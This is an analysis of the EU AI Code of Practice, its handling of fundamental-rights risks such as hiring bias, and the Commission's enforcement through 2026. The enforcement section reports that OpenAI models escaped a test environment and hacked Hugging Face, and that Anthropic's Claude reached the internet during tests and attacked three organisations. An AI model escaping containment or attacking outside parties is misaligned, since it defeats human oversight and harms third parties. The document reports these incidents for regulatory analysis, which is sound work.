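If the provider decides that the hiring bias is systemic, it must do nearly the same work as for a cyber or biological risk. It must write scenarios of how the harm could happen and evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. It must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and keep monitoring the model after release. It may put the model on the market only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict the release or first reduce the risk, for instance by cleaning the training data or fine-tuning the model.

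The duty to set tiers is the main difference. In March, CDT regretted that tiers, and the red lines that come with them, would not apply to fundamental rights. Measure 4.1 of the final Code makes tiers the normal method for every risk a signatory identifies, but for a risk outside the required list, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers are not suitable.

Providers could easily end up using that exception routinely for discrimination. They must define tiers by a model's capabilities and may also include its tendencies, but Appendix 1.3 classes discriminatory bias as a tendency. A model does not become more capable by ranking women lower, so the next capability level is hard to define. A provider that chooses another criterion, such as a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women, must still justify why meeting it makes the risk acceptable. It does not have to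 forecast when a future model will cross the next level, because that duty applies only to risks with tiers.

The AI Office receives the same information however the provider identified the risk: the evaluation results, the estimates, the mitigations and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outsiders may therefore never find out that a provider considered hiring bias and dropped it.

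### The demands and the results

The demands in the negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) had mixed success.

| What the letter's authors wanted | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every provider in the strictest class must assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights and democracy | Partly met | The search is compulsory, but full assessment and mitigation follow only if the provider finds the risk systemic |
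| This must include election manipulation | Met | Harmful manipulation is compulsory and now refers to large populations and democratic processes |
| The test for classifying models must not decide which risks count | Not met | A risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities |
| No further narrowing by severity or significance | Not met | Significant impact is an essential characteristic, and speed and irreversibility still count |
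| The Commission should reject a code that falls short | Not met | Virkkunen invited every provider to sign |

The two demands about narrowing also had the weakest legal basis, because the Chairs could hardly have removed conditions that are in Article 3(65) itself. But they could have put large-scale illegal discrimination back on the required list, where it was in December. That would have resolved the hiring example without changing the definition.

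The demand for rejection was conditional, and in July the negotiators disagreed about whether the condition had been met. The Commission also later took a narrow view of its role. When a member of Parliament complained about the Code's rules on energy data, the Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole and could not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. On that view, Virkkunen could not have fixed the list herself and could only accept the whole Code or reject it, losing the parts the negotiators liked.

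It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the letter. CDT had asked for much the same a week earlier, and the civil society coalition and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues did so within days. Over the whole process, the Chairs received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. In their statement, they credit providers, civil society and independent experts in general terms and do not mention the negotiators. The negotiators probably carried more weight than ordinary respondents because they had written the law, but the Chairs published nothing that shows which objections persuaded them.

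### The negotiators' verdicts

Some of the negotiators protested again before the Code was public. On 9 July, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions about late changes to the text. IAPP names Benifei, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, who had all signed the March letter, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who had not. The group objected to the "last-minute removal" of material on public transparency and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also asked how the Commission could claim to have followed due process when most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft and the Parliament had not been consulted.

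The complaint about process was serious, particularly after reports that American companies had privileged access. A comparison with the third draft, from March, supports the complaint about content less well. The final text was stronger on fundamental rights, and CDT had already criticised the third draft's transparency provisions for requiring publication only where necessary. The members may have been comparing the final text with a version that circulated in between.

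Benifei was more positive after the Code was published. He told IAPP that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won enough concessions that there was "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that on 16 July he and McNamara, who together chaired the Parliament's working group on implementing the Act, welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a necessary first layer of protection. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafters but thought the result balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands, including on fundamental rights. They called on every provider to sign.

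The two positions are compatible, because criticism might still have changed the text before publication, whereas a hostile verdict from the law's negotiators afterwards would have given companies an excuse not to sign the Code. But Benifei and McNamara spoke as chairs of the working group, not for everyone who had signed the March letter. In a LinkedIn post about the July questions, Voss said the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty.

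## What has been done about these risks since August 2025

By early December 2026 the European Commission had begun to enforce the AI Act against the largest AI companies. The cases it had made public concerned security, loss of control and copyright. None was about discrimination or elections, although the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the risks providers must address.

### The adequacy finding and the signatories

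On 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission's opinion covers both Article 53 and Article 55. The outcome went partly against the negotiators, since the two bodies accepted a Code with only four risks on the required list. But they were judging the final text, which requires a search for risks to fundamental rights, so their finding does not show that they would have accepted the third draft. The Court of Justice also remains free to decide what "specific" means.

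The European Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code as a voluntary tool (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025). An implementing act could go further and give the Code "general validity".

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model in the strictest class, so they would not have to look for risks to fundamental rights.

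Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. The chapter it signed covers the search for risks to fundamental rights, the issue raised in the letter, so xAI has made the same promises on that issue as Google and OpenAI.

Meta refused to sign the Code. DeepSeek, which Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had used as their example of a company that might sign and then ignore bias, is not on the list of signatories either. Article 55 binds providers of models with systemic risk whether or not they sign, but a company that doesn't sign has not promised to draw on the Code's examples of risks. If the AI Office thought such a company had neglected privacy, it would have to base its case on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which uses the word "specific" without defining it.

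### A year of duties without penalties

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply, and enforcement also starts then (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025; European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Providers of older models therefore have two more years than providers of new ones to deal with the same bias.

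For the first year, the Commission planned to rely partly on a panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert it to systemic risks. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission considered the AI Office able to act on such alerts from August 2025. But the panel's experts were not appointed until June 2026, so no one could issue these alerts for about ten of the twelve months.

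The AI Office has met companies in a taskforce of the code's signatories, which discussed harmful manipulation on 27 March 2026. Of the risks that the code requires providers to assess, this one comes closest to the concern about elections in the letter. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information is especially useful for assessing discrimination. A provider can test before release whether its model marks down women's job applications, but how many women miss out on jobs as a result depends on how employers use the model.

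Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described this as the end of the grace period.

### Whether signatories assess risks to fundamental rights

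A signature shows that a company has promised to search for such risks, but not whether it found any or then treated them as systemic. That information has to come from each company's safety and security framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk in general, and from its report on each model. The AI Office is entitled to the complete, unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it.

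To judge how a company handled risks to fundamental rights, readers need to know whether it named particular risks, such as discrimination or surveillance, whether it tested for them, and why it kept or dropped each one. A mention of fundamental rights in the introduction to its framework would be weak evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that describes an imaginary developer's policy and draws mainly on the Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not offer it as a recommendation. It therefore shows how a company could interpret the Code but is not evidence of what any company does.

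The imaginary developer reviews risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It always selects the four required risks for further assessment. It selects others based partly on whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and whether they could have a significant impact at scale. A real company could follow these steps in good faith and still assess only the required four.

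METR published one version of the template in August 2025 and another in November. The August version gave examples of further risks to review, including risks to freedom of expression and from concentrated power. The passage on listing risks in the November version has only the broad types. The August version also had the developer explain in its model cards, the documents that companies usually publish with a model, which risks it had considered and why it had included or excluded them. This practice goes beyond the Code. If signatories adopted it, outsiders could see whether a company had considered hiring bias and, if the company had excluded it, check why.

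The template also shows why the four required risks are easier to put into tiers than a risk like hiring bias, which has no equally natural scale of difficulty. For cyber offence, a model reaches METR's sample threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

Earlier comparisons can at best provide a baseline, because they cannot show whether signatories changed anything once they had to search for these risks. The civil society coalition criticised companies' frameworks in March 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) appeared the day after the final Code but compared companies' practices with the third draft.

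### What the Commission has asked and investigated

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had requested information from some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

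Monitoring is the most likely of these subjects to involve fundamental rights, because a provider that watches how people use its model may notice discriminatory or manipulative uses. But Virkkunen spoke mainly about protecting the models themselves.

The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which had earlier objected to the contents of the Code's required list. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*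 (2026).

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, state whether each case had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and security.

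On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

The Commission will also have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This problem would arise less often for the harms in the letter, since a model that ranks job applicants causes harm after release.

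These cases also do not depend on the disputed word "specific", because they are about hacking and loss of control, which every signatory has to assess. If the Commission investigates, it may show how closely it is willing to examine a company's risk assessment, which would matter for discrimination too. But the investigation would not show whether a provider may dismiss discrimination on the ground that weaker models also discriminate.

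Visibility probably explains the order of cases better than legal doctrine does. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, and OpenAI disclosed it. Biased hiring is spread across many employers, and individual decisions may not look suspicious.

The Commission's description of the law is broader than its first cases. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission press release, lists "threats to fundamental rights" among the large-scale harms that providers in the strictest class must address, alongside the four required risks. This supports the letter up to a point, since officials put those threats in the same list as nuclear and biological dangers. But a press release is not an authoritative interpretation of Article 3(65), and this one omits the condition of specificity, much as the letter did. The Commission also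 did not use it to announce the narrow interpretation that the Chairs had requested in July 2025.

The panel may address these risks later. At its November meeting, it discussed work on cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Socio-technical risks could well include discrimination and privacy, though the Commission's account of the meeting does not define the term.

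### Who can report a biased model, and which other rules apply

The AI Office has opened several reporting channels, but they serve some people better than others. A software company that finds bias in the model behind its hiring tool can report the model's provider through a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. The provider's employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The complaint tool for the general public, however, covers makers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These systems are mainly those made by the same company as the underlying model and those inside very large platforms. A woman rejected by an independent firm's hiring tool therefore does not seem able to use the complaint tool against the model's provider.

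The rules for finished products have also been delayed. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Employers must still obey equal treatment and data protection law, but the AI Act's rules for hiring tools will not apply to them until more than two years after providers' duties began. Until then, the Chairs' argument from other laws is much weaker, because a provider that uses it to leave hiring bias out of its assessment is relying on rules that are not yet in force.

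Benifei and McNamara, who co-wrote the letter, led the parliamentary working group that discussed the Omnibus after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, presented the proposal to the group, according to the European Parliament.

### The ban on nudification apps

The co-legislators acted on one harm without waiting for providers to decide whether it was systemic. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

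The final Code mentions such images only as an example of illegal content, so a provider could still conclude that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. On the strict reading, it would have a good argument, because fairly modest image models can produce fake nudes. That argument does not matter under a ban, because an app that does what the law forbids is illegal however simple its model is.

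Both sides of the dispute can find support in this. The Chairs had thought that other rules would suit some harms better than the Code, and in this case the co-legislators wrote such a rule. But the protection that the letter's signatories found missing from the third draft did not already exist in the Act in this form, so the co-legislators had to add it. The new rule took effect almost seventeen months after the Chairs finished the Code.

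The ban applies to AI systems, so a company that supplies only the underlying model may fall outside it. The search that the Code requires still matters for such a company, because the company can filter training data or train the model to refuse before anyone builds an app. The AI Office enforces the ban where one company offers both the app and the model, and where the system is part of a very large platform. National authorities must enforce it for all other systems, including small independent apps, and the Commission has acknowledged that this depends on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

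Lawmakers could not deal with biased hiring in quite the same way, because a biased model's rankings may each look reasonable, while a single fake nude made without consent is recognisable as forbidden. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but there is no dependable way to discover it. That would require testing across many applications, which the model's provider is well placed to do.
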